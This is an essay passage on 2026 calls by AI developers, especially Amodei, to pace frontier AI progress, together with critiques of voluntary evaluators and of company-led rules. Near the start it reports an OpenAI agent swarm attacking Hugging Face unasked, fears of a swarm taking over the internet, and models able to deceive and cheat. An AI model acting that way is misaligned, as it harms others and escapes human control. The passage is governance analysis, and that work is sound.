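In September 2026 some of the developers began to ask for restraint. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on the 12th, that companies had to slow the rate at which they made AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

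Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn from models capable enough to deceive and cheat.

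*Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Greg Bensinger and Deepa Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also called for a slowdown. President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that slowing down would only benefit China. Chinese state media accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". Vyshinsky had said much the same about Baruch. A proposal from whoever is ahead will invite this suspicion, whether or not it is deserved.

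Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced work more generally. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei described its voluntary measures as first steps towards following the whole framework, which it hoped to formalise over time. The White House had endorsed similar steps in an accord on superintelligence and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

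None of this amounts to the halt that MIRI wants. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he supports continued American limits on chip exports. Under his plan, companies would keep training more capable models, but more slowly. The extra time might be enough if he is right that careful developers can make AI safe, but if MIRI is right about the danger, the slowdown would lengthen the acute risk period without ending it.

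### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public. Karpf points out that the company could revise its commitments whenever they hindered it.

Karpf is especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff, do similar work and earn a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before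 Enron collapsed.

Karpf's argument is strong against voluntary monitoring but weaker against the plan as a whole. In September Amodei had already called on governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he proposed legislation that would bind Anthropic too. Karpf's remaining objection is that a company should not shape the rules it will have to follow. Legislators can hardly avoid hearing from the people who know most about the technology, but they could also hear from its critics and fund their own inspectors.

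A company that slows its own research decides only for itself, which it has every right to do. A company that asks a legislature to slow everyone is making a proposal, which legislators can reject, amend, or pass and later repeal. If they pass it, rivals must obey because the legislature voted for it, and they can challenge the law in court. A company that disables its rivals' computers makes the decision for them, and no one can refuse. These differences would remain even if all three companies were equally worried and wanted research to move at the same speed.

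An agreement among the companies falls somewhere in between. Rivals who agree to produce less are normally forming a cartel, which competition law forbids because a few firms would be setting a rule for the whole market. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. That is a good reason for a public body to approve and supervise such an agreement, so that it limits dangerous work and does not simply protect the firms already ahead.

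Self-restraint still leaves important decisions to private companies. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Until a legislature acts, Anthropic will judge that for itself, and the people who would bear the risk have no vote. Each company can also speed up again, and if all of them slow down, the leader keeps whatever ability it has to overpower the rest. Critch worried about laboratories that intend to use such an ability. Outsiders cannot easily see an intention, so a public promise to slow down cannot rule it out, but truly independent evaluators might notice the preparations.

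Congress had made little progress on AI bills by September, and it is free to reject them. A developer that asks for a law leaves the decision with the public only if it accepts a refusal, rather than treating it as proof that it must act alone. Russell also began by hoping for international control, but by his own account he started urging a threat of war as soon as Russia rejected the Baruch Plan.
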